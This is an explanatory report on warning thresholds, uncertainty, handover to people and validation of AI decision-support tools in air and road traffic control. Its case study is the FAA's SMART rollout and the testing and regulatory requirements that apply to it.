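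Evidence from real operations is more reassuring about false alarms. *False alerts in the ATC conflict alert system* examined the radar tracks around 497 alerts and found that 47% were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones, so there was no sign that controllers had begun to ignore the alerts. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, which suggests that they used it as a backup to their own judgement. False alerts can still have harms that this comparison would miss. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a paper on controllers in West African airspace, describes them as a distraction that can raise workload and reduce awareness of the traffic.

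### What the combined studies show

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 74 studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, according to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026). The combination did better where people outperformed the AI and worse where the AI outperformed people. Neither showing the AI's confidence nor showing explanations accounted for the differences between studies.

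That comparison sets a high standard. Suppose a person is right 65% of the time, the software 85%, and the person using the software 78%. The software has raised the person's accuracy by 13 points, but the meta-analysis counts this as a 7-point loss because the software alone would have done better. The 13-point gain matters more where the rules require a person to make the decision, though the 7-point loss is a reason to ask whether the person should be making it.

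Berger and colleagues re-examined the same 74 studies and found that most had given people little chance to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 tasks, without practice or feedback. Only ten studies included conditions in which participants found out the right answers. The table shows how the person and the system together compared with the better of the two alone, in standard deviations, with 95% ranges.

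| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Feedback looks helpful, especially with explanations, but the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Both ranges for studies with feedback include zero, and the figure for feedback with explanations rests on only 24 of the 370 results. No study assigned some participants to get feedback and others to get none, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. It is still plausible that feedback helps, because Li and Steyvers saw people improve within 50 trials when they got feedback on every trial.

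*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments and found that telling people about uncertainty had no overall effect on their trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the experiments found no effect. Most used invented situations without real communicators, so they don't rule out an effect on an operator who uses the same system every day. Even so, they make a general fear of losing trust a weak reason for hiding uncertainty. They don't show whether people decide better, since decisions can improve or get worse while trust stays the same.

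### From online volunteers to control rooms

Trained operators might benefit more than online participants from being told how uncertain a system is, because operators often have evidence that the software lacks, such as a pilot's radio call or the view from a window. A controller who knows that a forecast is weak can give that evidence more weight, whereas the participants in Marusich and colleagues' experiments had no other evidence.

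Other differences suggest that online experiments understate the risk of overreliance. The AI in these experiments was typically wrong in 12% to 50% of cases, so participants met an error every few minutes. A working traffic system may go for weeks without a serious failure, and Kunze and colleagues cite research in which people missed more failures as failures became rarer. Online participants also had one task at a time and could usually answer at their own pace. The extra workload in the driving simulator suggests that a display which helps someone with a single decision may take too much attention when there are 15 aircraft to watch. Higher stakes could make people more cautious, as Li and colleagues point out, but cautious people can reject good advice as well as bad.

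The result most likely to carry over is that people take a stated confidence at face value when they can't see the outcomes. Experience doesn't prevent this unless it includes those outcomes. A controller with 20 years in the job may never have learned how many of the conflicts predicted at 70% would have happened.

The size of any benefit is much harder to transfer. None of these controller studies compared calibrated probabilities with no probabilities. Tielrooij's test of a landing-time display for Schiphol came closer and found no clear benefit, but the participants were not controllers. A centre could run the comparison itself by replaying recorded traffic to its own staff, with and without the stated uncertainty. It would need many cases in which the software is wrong. With only 20 such cases, staff who catch half of the errors on average could easily score anywhere from about 30% to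 70%.

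## When should the system warn, stay silent or hand over?

Software that forecasts a danger can warn, stay silent, or hand the case to a person when it can't judge the case well enough. The choice depends on how serious the outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A 1% chance is enough to warn of a collision but not of slow traffic at a junction.

### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of acting, such as the fuel and attention that an unnecessary turn takes, and let L be the loss that acting would avoid. Acting costs C whether or not the danger was real. If the probability of harm is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

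p × L > C, or p > C / L

This rule gave the 20% threshold for salting a road (£1,000 divided by £5,000). If a collision costs 1,000 times as much as a warning, the threshold is 0.1%. A 1% chance of collision is ten times that threshold, so it justifies a warning even though 99 of every 100 such warnings will be false.

L includes only the loss that the action would prevent. If a warning comes so late that it prevents only half of the collisions, L halves and the threshold doubles. If it comes too late to prevent any, it isn't worth giving.

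Other versions of the rule weight each kind of error by how bad it is. If a false alarm has weight F and a miss has weight M, the threshold is F / (F + M). *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) gives the example of an unnoticed collision that is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or about 9%.

Whether a warning threshold is sound depends on the costs assumed for a missed failure and a false alarm. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) weighs rebuilding and deaths against traffic disruption, and treats its threshold as valid only for those costs, which vary by region. Because a collapse usually costs far more than a closure, its system starts warning while the risk is still low. An agency that sets a threshold without discussing costs still assumes some. A threshold of 50%, for example,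 implies that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

Low thresholds also require accurate low probabilities. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) compares formulas for combining probabilities from several sources. At a cost ratio of 0.5, four of them led to the same decisions. At 0.2, two averaging formulas led to higher losses than necessary, in one case 0.182 when 0.165 was possible. A model can therefore do well in a test with a 50% threshold and still be a poor basis for safety warnings.

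### Confidence in a track is not risk

A threshold on confidence in a track is different from a threshold on risk. The risk is roughly

chance that the object is there × chance of a collision if it is

Suppose faint radar echoes give a 30% chance that a vehicle is entering a runway, and a vehicle there would have a 50% chance of being hit. The collision risk is 15%, or 150 times the 0.1% threshold. A second track almost certainly belongs to a real vehicle, but that vehicle is parked far from any runway, so its risk is close to zero. Software that checks for collisions only when it has 90% confidence in a track would ignore the first vehicle and check the second. ASDE-X gave no alert at LaGuardia because it lacked high-confidence tracks of the trucks.

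### Why most warnings are false

Designers still have a good reason to demand strong evidence before the system warns: when danger is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most warnings false. Suppose 1 situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and the software warns in 99% of dangerous situations and 2% of safe ones. In 100,000 situations, it gives 99 true warnings and 1,998 false ones, so only about 1 warning in 21 is true. Catching every danger would hardly change that, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would make about 1 warning in 3 true.

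The cost-loss rule easily justifies a warning with a 1 in 21 chance of being true. But if the threshold is 0.1% and 1 situation in 1,000 is dangerous, the rule also justifies a warning about any situation slightly more dangerous than average. C leaves out the effect of each false warning on how people treat the next one. If the 1,998 false warnings led controllers to ignore one in ten of the 99 true warnings, they would heed only 89. A stricter setting that caught 92 of the 100 dangers, with few enough false alarms that controllers heeded every warning, would prevent more harm. The evidence that controllers start ignoring alerts is mixed, so this effect is hard to measure.

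A small false-positive rate per check can still mean frequent false alarms. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that uses sound to warn drivers of hidden hazards. When its designers limited false positives to 1%, 2% and 5% of short stretches of hazard-free audio, it gave 58, 107 and 262 false alarms an hour, respectively. They had only about six minutes of such audio, so the first figure is based on six alarms. That is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but enough to show that a 1% limit was far too loose.

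Air traffic controllers have dealt with unnecessary alerts for decades. A nuisance alert may concern a real problem that the controller is already handling, whereas a false alert predicts something that would not have happened even if nobody had acted. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts were nuisances in en route centres and 44% in the terminal facilities that handle traffic near airports. For en route low-altitude warnings, they estimated 91%.

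Some centres respond by switching the alerts off. IFATCA's *Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2025), from the international federation of controllers' associations, describes a South American operator whose system used a telephone ring for every kind of alert. The alerts rang all day until the operator silenced them. A European approach unit turned off its conflict alert because technicians could not adjust it to the unit's own separation minimum.

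Better information can reduce false alarms without a stricter threshold. In *Tactical Separation and Safety Alerting System for Terminal Airspace*, Tang found that 85% of the existing system's alerts were false in recorded traffic from two US facilities. Aircraft near an airport routinely make large turns, so predictions that ignore their routes are often wrong. Tang's prototype used flight plans, published procedures and altitude clearances, and gave an alert only after it had predicted a problem over several radar updates. It avoided those false alerts. In a separate test on simulated traffic, 8% of its alerts about lost separation were false.

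### From position errors to a conflict probability

To apply the cost-loss rule to two aircraft, the software needs the probability that they will come too close. The simplest method extends both paths in straight lines. If x is the position of the other aircraft relative to one's own and V is the speed and direction at which the two are closing, the time to the closest approach is

t = (V · x) / |V|²

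Suppose the other aircraft is 40 nautical miles ahead and 6 miles to the side, and the two are closing at 8 miles a minute along the forward direction. Then t, the time to closest approach, is 8 × 40 / 8², or five minutes, and they will pass 6 miles apart. That is above the 5-mile minimum, so software that ignores errors predicts no conflict.

Now suppose each aircraft's sideways speed is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.2 miles a minute. After five minutes, each aircraft's sideways position has a standard deviation of 1 mile. If the errors are independent, their variances add up to 2, so the passing distance has a standard deviation of 1.4 miles. The chance that it is below 5 miles is 24%. *Conflict Probability Estimation for Free Flight* (Paielli and Erzberger, 1996) presented an early method of this kind, which models the errors in both paths as bell curves.

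Related errors change the result, because the variance of the distance is

σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. An unexpected wind pushes neighbouring aircraft the same way, which largely cancels out in the distance between them. With ρ = 0.8, the standard deviation falls to 0.6 miles and the chance of a conflict to 6%. For a pair predicted to pass 4 miles apart, the same correlation raises the chance from 76% to 94%. Ignoring it therefore causes false alarms for the first pair and false doubt about the second. Prandini (2005), in *Aircraft conflict prediction in presence of a spatially correlated wind field*, built a model in which the wind's effects on two aircraft become more alike as they get closer.

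Errors also persist over time. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Methodology for Aircraft Conflict Detection Under Wind Uncertainty* (2024), which uses sets of alternative weather forecasts, found that the distance between aircraft at one moment strongly affects the chance of a conflict later. If the chance of a conflict is 10% at each of five moments, treating the moments as independent gives a 41% chance of at least one conflict. If the same wind error lasts throughout, that chance may be little more than 10%.

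The problem is harder for small drones, because they may fly within 50 metres of each other. Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, simulated software that looks 15 seconds ahead. When a drone was due to enter another drone's protected zone in exactly 15 seconds, a single check detected this less than half the time. An error is about as likely to put the predicted entry after the 15-second limit as before it, and some errors move the predicted path out of the zone altogether.

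Repeated checks help, but they help less if the same error persists from one check to the next. If each check has a 40% chance of detection, five independent checks would all miss 8% of the time, while five checks with the same error would all miss 60% of the time. Rahman and colleagues may also have simulated position errors that were too small. They assumed that 95% of positions were within 30 metres of the truth, which implies a standard deviation of about 12 metres in each direction, but they used about 6 metres.

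### When worse data make the risk look smaller

A computed probability can fall just because the data have got worse. Suppose two ships are heading straight for each other according to the best estimate, and they will collide if they pass within 0.1 miles. If the passing distance has a standard deviation of 0.1 miles, the chance of a collision is 68%. With a standard deviation of 1 mile it is 8%, and with 10 miles it is 0.8%. The ships are no safer with the worse data. The figure falls because the software spreads the same total probability over a wider range of possible passing distances.

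Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) analysed this effect, known as probability dilution, in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*. A NASA group treats a collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. If position uncertainty is ten times the satellites' combined radius, this threshold catches about 91% of impending head-on collisions, but at 20 times it catches 65%. Above about 34 times it catches none, because the calculated probability stays below the threshold even when the best estimate is a direct hit. For a combined radius of 5 metres, that is an uncertainty of about 170 metres.

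Balch and colleagues blame the rule that probabilities add up to 1. Any belief not given to "collision" goes to "no collision", which leaves no way to express "don't know". They conclude that such probabilities are unsafe as measures of risk. But if 0.8% of such encounters really do end in a collision, the figure is correct and most evasive manoeuvres would be unnecessary. Both points hold, because a system that acts on calibrated probabilities can minimise average loss and still miss every collision that happens while the data are poor.

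An alternative is to manoeuvre whenever the regions that might contain the two objects overlap, which caps the chance of missing a collision. However, poor data lead to more manoeuvres, which could stop traffic in a busy port.

A separate "picture unreliable" message avoids that choice because it calls only for a quick check. Looking out of the window or asking a pilot for a position takes seconds, so the cost-loss rule justifies doing so at a much lower level of risk than it would justify a turn. The message should identify the affected area or track, and it must be rare enough that people still act on it.

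### Graded alerts

Warnings can also have grades, each with its own probability threshold. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) sets thresholds of 50%, 25% and 20% for increasingly severe floods. A miss is therefore treated as equally bad as a false alarm at the lowest level, three times as bad at the next and four times as bad at the highest. Forecasters issue a yellow warning if the chance of water above 3 metres is at least 50%, and an orange one if the chance of water above 4 metres is at least 25%.

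In air traffic control, the level of warning can depend on how much time is left. When a conflict is 15 minutes away, waiting for a better forecast does little harm because a small turn will still work later. IFATCA describes systems in two countries that give an early advisory, which the controller can acknowledge and silence. If separation is still about to be lost, a second alert sounds, and the controller cannot silence it until the aircraft are safely apart.

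In *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers*, Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy estimate the probability of conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead by simulating each encounter many times with different winds, speeds and pilot delays. Their software shows the conflict area in red if the probability is above 90%, orange from 40% to 90%, and green below 40%. They assumed these limits instead of deriving them from the consequences of false alarms and missed conflicts. Green may be reasonable for a 39% chance of conflict when there is plenty of time, but not when a controller has to act now.

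Ten people, two of them qualified controllers, rated the concept 8.2 out of 10 on average. The conflict areas took more than ten seconds to update, and six people rated the speed poorly. The trial collected opinions and did not test whether anyone made better decisions.

### When to decline and hand over

Abstention means that the software gives no answer because its evidence is too weak, and a person has to review the case instead. Whether this makes sense depends on the losses from each choice. Suppose the loss is 1,000 for a missed danger, 10 for acting and 1 for a review. If the reviewer is always right, action follows a review only when the danger is real, so the average loss with a review is 1 + 10p, where p is the probability that the danger is real. That is lower than the average loss from doing nothing when p is above about 0.1%, and lower than the loss from acting at once when p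 is below 90%, so almost every doubtful case should go to the reviewer.

If the reviewer misses one danger in ten, the average loss from handing over becomes 1 + 109p, where p is the probability of danger. Handing over now has the lowest average loss only when p is between about 0.1% and 8%. Above 8%, the software should warn straight away. Handing over is therefore a poor default for serious risks unless the person is very reliable.

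A model may be confident about data unlike anything in its training, so low confidence should not be the only trigger for abstaining. A separate check can measure how far each input lies from the training examples and flag any that lie further away than 99% of ordinary cases. This will flag about 1% of ordinary inputs, and some flagged inputs will be harmless, such as a bus with new paintwork. The check will also miss bad data that look normal, such as the repeated GPS speeds in Ohio, each of which was an ordinary speed.

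A handover only helps if the person has enough time. IFATCA's summary of a study by Friedman-Berg and colleagues gives 20 seconds as the minimum for a controller to notice an alert, choose a response and pass it on, and for the pilot and aircraft to respond. Experts who advised Tang considered 40 seconds adequate. Nöhren and colleagues use an average delay of 17 seconds between a controller's instruction to turn or change altitude and a visible change on radar. With that delay, a 20-second warning leaves the controller about three seconds to understand the situation and decide, and a 40-second warning leaves about 23.

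Earlier warnings give controllers more time but are less certain. According to the FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs*, a preliminary field study suggested that cutting the look-ahead time from 40 seconds to 30 or 35 might reduce nuisance alerts without harming safety. The agency then tested shorter times in an eight-week simulation with controllers. A 30-second limit would leave the controller about 13 seconds.

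Measured response times are much longer than these minimums. After a conflict alert, controllers took a median of 88 seconds to give an instruction. This doesn't show how fast a controller can take over an unfamiliar problem, because the controllers had often seen the problem already, and in 67% of situations they acted before the alert. The drivers who took over more safely in the fog simulator had already seen the car's level of uncertainty, which suggests that preparation should begin well before the handover. Uber's test car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for a handover.

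The person taking over also needs better data than the software has. A tower controller may be able to see a truck that the radar has lost, but a controller in a windowless centre who sees the same faulty track as the software can only ask the pilot. IFATCA's policy is that controllers should not be liable for incidents caused by inaccurate data that they could not check.

An outage can cause many handovers at once. If software receives 300 cases an hour and hands over 2% of them, staff get six. If a radar failure raises the share to 40%, they get 120. At one European centre, controllers reduce the flow of flights when engineers switch off the conflict alert. This gives controllers more time for each case, and reducing traffic is easier before a failure than during one.

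### Falling back to a simpler method

Sometimes no one is free to take over, and the software has to continue with a simpler method. For road icing, the simplest is to salt every night or never salt. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) judges forecasts against whichever of these is cheaper. If ice forms on 10% of nights and salting costs 20% of the loss it prevents on an icy night, never salting is cheaper, so a forecast is worth using only if acting on it costs less overall than never salting.

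A fallback must not depend on the data that failed, and the system must signal when it switches to the fallback, which the Royal Majesty's GPS unit did not do effectively. A fallback need not perform much worse than the main method. In their October 2026 study of traffic signals, Long and colleagues tested MaxPressure, a rule that gives a green light to the traffic whose queue is longest relative to the queue on the road ahead. It uses no forecasts, but it reduced queues by 20.4% compared with fixed timings. If its forecasts fail, a city could use MaxPressure as long as queue counts still arrive, and fixed timings if they don't.

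### Better forecasts without shorter queues

That study mainly aimed to test whether forecasts would improve on such simple control. The researchers used 29 days of traffic data from April 2023 in Xuancheng, China, and simulated nine junctions from 7 to 8 a.m. on seven test days. Their models predicted how many vehicles would enter the network in each of the next 15 minutes. The forecast error was 4.0% lower than that of historical averages for each entry road, and 3.9% lower when the forecasts were split by the direction vehicles would go.

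Coverage of the 90% intervals fell from 90.7% overall to 75.7% at high demand. This shortfall matters to a traffic manager, but it does not prove that the intervals were badly calibrated, because the researchers selected the high-demand cases by their outcome. Even with perfect 90% intervals, the true value is above the interval 5% of the time, and all of those misses could fall among the high-demand cases. If a fifth of all cases counted as high demand, perfect intervals could therefore have only 75% coverage there.

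The more advanced controllers simulated the next 60 seconds for every workable combination of signals and chose the combination with the lowest penalty. One controller assumed no new arrivals, one used the forecasts, and one was given the actual future departures. A vehicle-second is one vehicle queueing for one second.

| Controller | Queues (vehicle-seconds) | Vehicles leaving the network | Share of road-time at least 80% full |
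|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 1,069,814 | 2,968 | 13.6% |
| MaxPressure | 851,685 | 3,073 | 9.6% |
| Look-ahead, no new arrivals | 851,022 | 3,103 | 10.4% |
| Look-ahead with forecasts | 902,821 | 3,028 | 10.3% |
| Look-ahead with true departures | 879,866 | 3,090 | 10.0% |

Queues were 6.1% longer with forecasts than with the assumption of no new arrivals, but the 95% range runs from 12.9% longer to 1.2% shorter. Forecasts helped on three of the seven days. With the true departures, queues were 3.4% longer (range 7.2% longer to 3.1% shorter). Both ranges include zero, so these results do not show whether forecasts help or harm signal control.

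The result with true departures is the most informative, because more accurate forecasts are unlikely to help a controller that gains nothing from perfect ones. Long and colleagues give four reasons why forecasts may fail to help:

- A controller can only use data that exist when it decides. An earlier version used the vehicle count for a minute that had not finished and counted some arrivals twice. Correcting this did not produce shorter queues.
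- Only two of the nine junctions had more than one useful signal setting, so at the other seven no forecast could change anything. The total number of vehicles on an entry road also does not show which way they will turn.
- The controller's internal model shared green time among competing queues in proportion to their length, while the simulator served vehicles in order of arrival. Better information can make a controller act more boldly on a wrong model.
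- The controller tried to limit both queues and nearly full roads. Knowing the true departures reduced the time roads were nearly full by 3.8%, also an uncertain difference, while queues grew.

The software could use future information in principle. When a known burst of traffic was approaching an invented junction, it cut the controller's own penalty score by 61.5%. The study does not separate the effects of the four reasons, and a city with more flexible signals might get a different result.

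A companion study, *Joint Upper-Bound Coverage and Route-Choice Utility* (Long, Lei and colleagues, 2026), also points to the decision rule. It used recorded road speeds from Beijing and Chengdu to choose among three routes for each of 150 trips, over 14 test days per city. The software calculated an upper bound on each route's travel time and picked the route with the lowest bound. The researchers then widened the bounds, aiming for all three travel times to fall within their bounds 90% of the time.

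| Test | Coverage before | Coverage after | Change in late trips (percentage points) | Change in average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 83.2% | 92.3% | +0.16 | +0.6 s |
| Chengdu, first model | 75.1% | 88.3% | +0.78 | +3.1 s |
| Chengdu, second model | 74.0% | 90.6% | +0.92 | +4.4 s |

Widening the bounds improved coverage but slightly increased lateness, because it changed the order of the routes. Suppose route A usually takes 20 minutes with an upper bound of 25, and route B usually takes 22 with an upper bound of 25.5. The software picks A because its bound is lower. If calibration adds 5 minutes to A's bound and 3.5 to B's, because A is less predictable, the bounds become 30 and 29, and the software picks B, even though it is usually slower. When the researchers added the same margin to every route, the choices did not change.

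In Chengdu, a model with 14.9% less error in its speed forecasts lowered the share of late trips by 1.46 percentage points under the original bounds. Changing the rule for choosing a route also helped. With that model, picking the route with the lowest average time made 16.8% of trips late, compared with 17.5% for the original bounds and 18.4% for the calibrated ones. Always picking the route that turned out fastest would have left 12.8% late. The test replayed recorded speeds, so it does not show how traffic would change if many drivers followed the same advice.

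## What must be shown before such a system is put into service?

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), the newest planning tool in American air traffic management, went into national use before its evaluation was over. It combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, airport capacity and controller staffing, to predict where airspace will be too crowded and recommend other routes and departure times. The FAA began using it around Washington on 21 September 2026 and planned to evaluate it for 90 days. On 10 November, after 50 days, the agency extended it to all 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*.

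AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* describes how people review each recommendation several times. Specialists in Washington study the system's output and send recommendations to the FAA's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to individual facilities, where local managers accept or decline them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

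### What the FAA has shown so far

The FAA says that between the Washington launch and the national expansion, SMART helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is three or four flights a day, and a total saving of 1,800 minutes and about 14,000 gallons. These savings depend on an estimate of how long each flight would have taken on its original route, and the average leaves out every other flight. If the new routes had delayed 400 other aircraft by two minutes each, those delays would have offset 800 of the 1,800 minutes saved without changing the published average.

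Members of Congress have asked for other evidence. In a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they requested SMART's measured performance in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages. They also asked how the FAA records overrides and what would make the 90-day evaluation a success. Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office for an audit. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that they wanted the audit to cover the FAA's safety risk assessments and whether the agency has measurable standards for reliability.

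On 24 November, lawmakers wrote that they had still received no substantive proof of validation, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. Davis's *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* reports that officials have said phased testing, staff training and assessments came before the expansion. But at a hearing on 1 December, the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, named no specific benchmarks when a congressman asked for them. He said that a safety officer was part of the project and that the tool was separate from controllers' systems.

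The developer, Air Space Intelligence, already supplies similar software to airlines. Its chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, replied to critics in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the tool does not automate air traffic control and that a human manager makes every decision. He attributed much of the scepticism to unfamiliarity and invited critics to see the technology. A demonstration of the software on an ordinary day can't replace results from bad days.

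Little is public about how SMART handles bad data. Before the company won the FAA contract, AWS, the Amazon cloud business that hosts its software, said in a blog post that the company had "invested heavily" in understanding the scope, quality and "temperament" of each data stream. That suggests that the company's engineers take the problem seriously, but the post doesn't explain what the software does when a stream stops. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a short fact sheet, promises a "single shared real-time picture" and does not mention data quality or uncertainty.

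The agency's weather software has a feature that shows planners how uncertain a forecast is. The feature, still in testing according to the FAA's *Confidence Metrics*, forecasts how much traffic a block of airspace can take in each of the next eight hours. A machine-learning model combines several weather forecasts with their past performance. Planners see a line for the most likely value and a shaded band for the probable range. If a block normally takes 80 flights an hour, a forecast of 50% with a band from 30% to 70% means about 40 flights, with a probable range of 24 to 56. Whether SMART's users see anything similar is not public.

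On 13 November, three days after the national expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped departures across the country for nearly five hours. Officials and the developer said SMART had nothing to do with it. According to Military + Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, the FAA says excess network traffic overwhelmed older equipment and made data unstable at 17 of the 22 centres. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that, according to the agency, SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. This is a good reason to believe that SMART did not cause the failure, but it does not show whether the failure degraded SMART's forecasts or whether the people reading them could have noticed.

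### What the rules ask for

The closest American requirement is M-25-21, a memorandum from the White House budget office. According to the October letter, it classifies AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" as high-impact. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact with an independent review, and train its operators. The lawmakers asked whether the Department of Transportation had classified SMART as high-impact. A lawyer could argue either way, since SMART advises the people who manage traffic but does not control traffic itself.

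The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more detailed guidance in its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, which covers systems that assist a person or work with one as a team. The developer first defines the operating limits, meaning the conditions and ranges of input in which the model has to work. The developer then sets requirements for the data's accuracy, origin and completeness, and shows that the training and test data represent those conditions. In service, the system monitors whether its inputs stay within these limits and alerts the user when they do not.

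For a national planning tool, the limits might be that at least 20 of the 22 centres are sending stable data and that no weather reading is more than ten minutes old. With 17 centres unstable, as on 13 November, the tool would be far outside these limits and should show its users a message saying so.

Guidance is not binding, but in November 2025 EASA took a first step towards rules by proposing common specifications for trustworthy AI. Later proposals would apply these specifications to particular fields of aviation.

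Developers also need an agreed way to prove compliance. EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation, began work in 2019 on a joint standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Engineers can trace the code in ordinary aircraft software back to written requirements, but they can't do this for the individual numbers inside a neural network, so more of the evidence has to come from the data, the training process and the tests.

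In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. It extends two older standards to trained models. ISO 26262 deals with components that break, and ISO 21448 with components that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as an undamaged camera in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 also adds requirements for datasets and for monitoring after release. It does not cover the software in a road traffic centre.

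Traffic centres in Europe come under the EU AI Act, which treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management of road traffic. Three of its articles bear directly on poor data:

- Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it, and what users need to know to interpret the output.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets the people in charge spot malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output.
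- Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and as much resilience as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backups. It also covers deliberate attacks, such as inputs designed to make a model fail.

For cars, ships' equipment and aviation, the Act works indirectly, because the rules for each sector have to take these requirements into account.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including road traffic, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A European road agency could therefore put a system into service today without meeting Articles 13 to 15, but it would be unwise to buy one that could not meet them once they apply.

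### Does a human decision-maker make the tool low-risk?

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers remain in charge. There is a good case for this view. SMART makes most of its recommendations before take-off, when a mistake usually causes a delay and there is time to correct it. If a bad route sends two aircraft towards the same point, a controller with separate equipment still has to keep them apart. Managers also have no perfect forecast to use instead. *Measuring Uncertainty in Airspace Demand Predictions for Traffic Flow Management Applications*, from the research organisation MITRE, says it is commonly accepted that predictions of how many flights will enter a controller's airspace are significantly uncertain.

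Reviewers who rely on the same information may miss the same errors. If three reviewers in turn each independently caught half of the bad recommendations, one in eight would get through, but half would get through if all three relied on the same forecast and missed the same errors. A bad plan can also make a controller's work harder without causing a collision. If a sector can safely handle 18 aircraft and a plan based on a wrong storm forecast sends it 25, the controller may decline further traffic, but someone must still find room for the aircraft already in the air.

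Reviewers also need to know the tool well enough to question its recommendations. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the controllers' union said it had no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation. The October letter relays reports that some frontline staff heard of the launch only days in advance or not at all. These complaints come from one side of a dispute, and most of the people they describe are not the specialists who review SMART's output first. But they make it harder to assume that everyone in the chain could recognise a bad recommendation.

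Human control therefore lowers the risk mainly because there is time to correct a plan and because controllers have separate equipment. An organisation chart cannot show whether the reviewers also catch bad forecasts. Similarly, the EU's AI Act can exempt a listed use that does not materially influence a decision, but having a person make the final decision is not enough by itself for an exemption.

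### Testing software like a trainee

The training of human controllers can provide test standards. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has used a framework based on that training to test software agents that control simulated air traffic. Such a framework has a practical advantage over a benchmark score because instructors already know what competent work looks like and which mistakes should fail a candidate.

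However, exams for people do not usually test abilities that almost everyone has. An examiner has little reason to check whether a trainee would find it odd that every aircraft on the screen had stopped moving at once, but software might keep issuing instructions to the frozen tracks. A framework based on human training therefore needs extra tests for faults that a person would notice without being taught.

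Other trials had people use the software but did not measure their decisions. One tested the conflict-area display that Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy developed at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. The display received favourable ratings, but these cannot show whether a controller would reject a conflict area drawn from bad data.

### A test with deliberately damaged data

Fault injection means damaging a system's inputs on purpose and observing what happens. A traffic agency can do this safely by replaying recorded days for which it knows what the weather and traffic actually did. For a planning tool, the test might include these faults:

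| Fault | How to create it | What the tool should do |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Cut the data from five control centres for two hours | Widen its ranges for that airspace or decline to give a recommendation |
| Delay | Supply weather data 30 minutes old with a current time stamp | Flag that aircraft are turning away from airspace the forecast shows as clear |
| Bias | Overstate an airport's landing capacity by 10% | Detect the gap between planned and actual landings |
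| Contradiction | Supply two forecasts that place a storm 60 miles apart | Show both, or recommend a route that avoids both |
| Hidden fallback | Replace live traffic data with historical averages | Label the affected forecasts as estimates |

Each fault should vary in size, because small ones can be the hardest to detect. If weather data is half an hour old, a storm moving at 30 mph has travelled 15 miles since the data was recorded, so a route that appears to pass 20 miles ahead of it would pass only 5 miles ahead. Bedford told Congress that 19 flights to Reagan National Airport had to divert when a storm moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it. Replaying that day would test his claim, and replaying it again with SMART's weather data delayed would show how much the benefit depends on timely data.

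A bias can build up without any single reading looking wrong. If an airport can land 40 aircraft an hour but the tool assumes 44, it may schedule four too many each hour. After three hours, 12 aircraft are waiting, and the last of them will land 18 minutes late.

Tests should also combine faults. A storm can close a runway, delay the weather feed and fill the radio frequencies at the same time, and a backup that works for each problem alone may fail when all three happen together.

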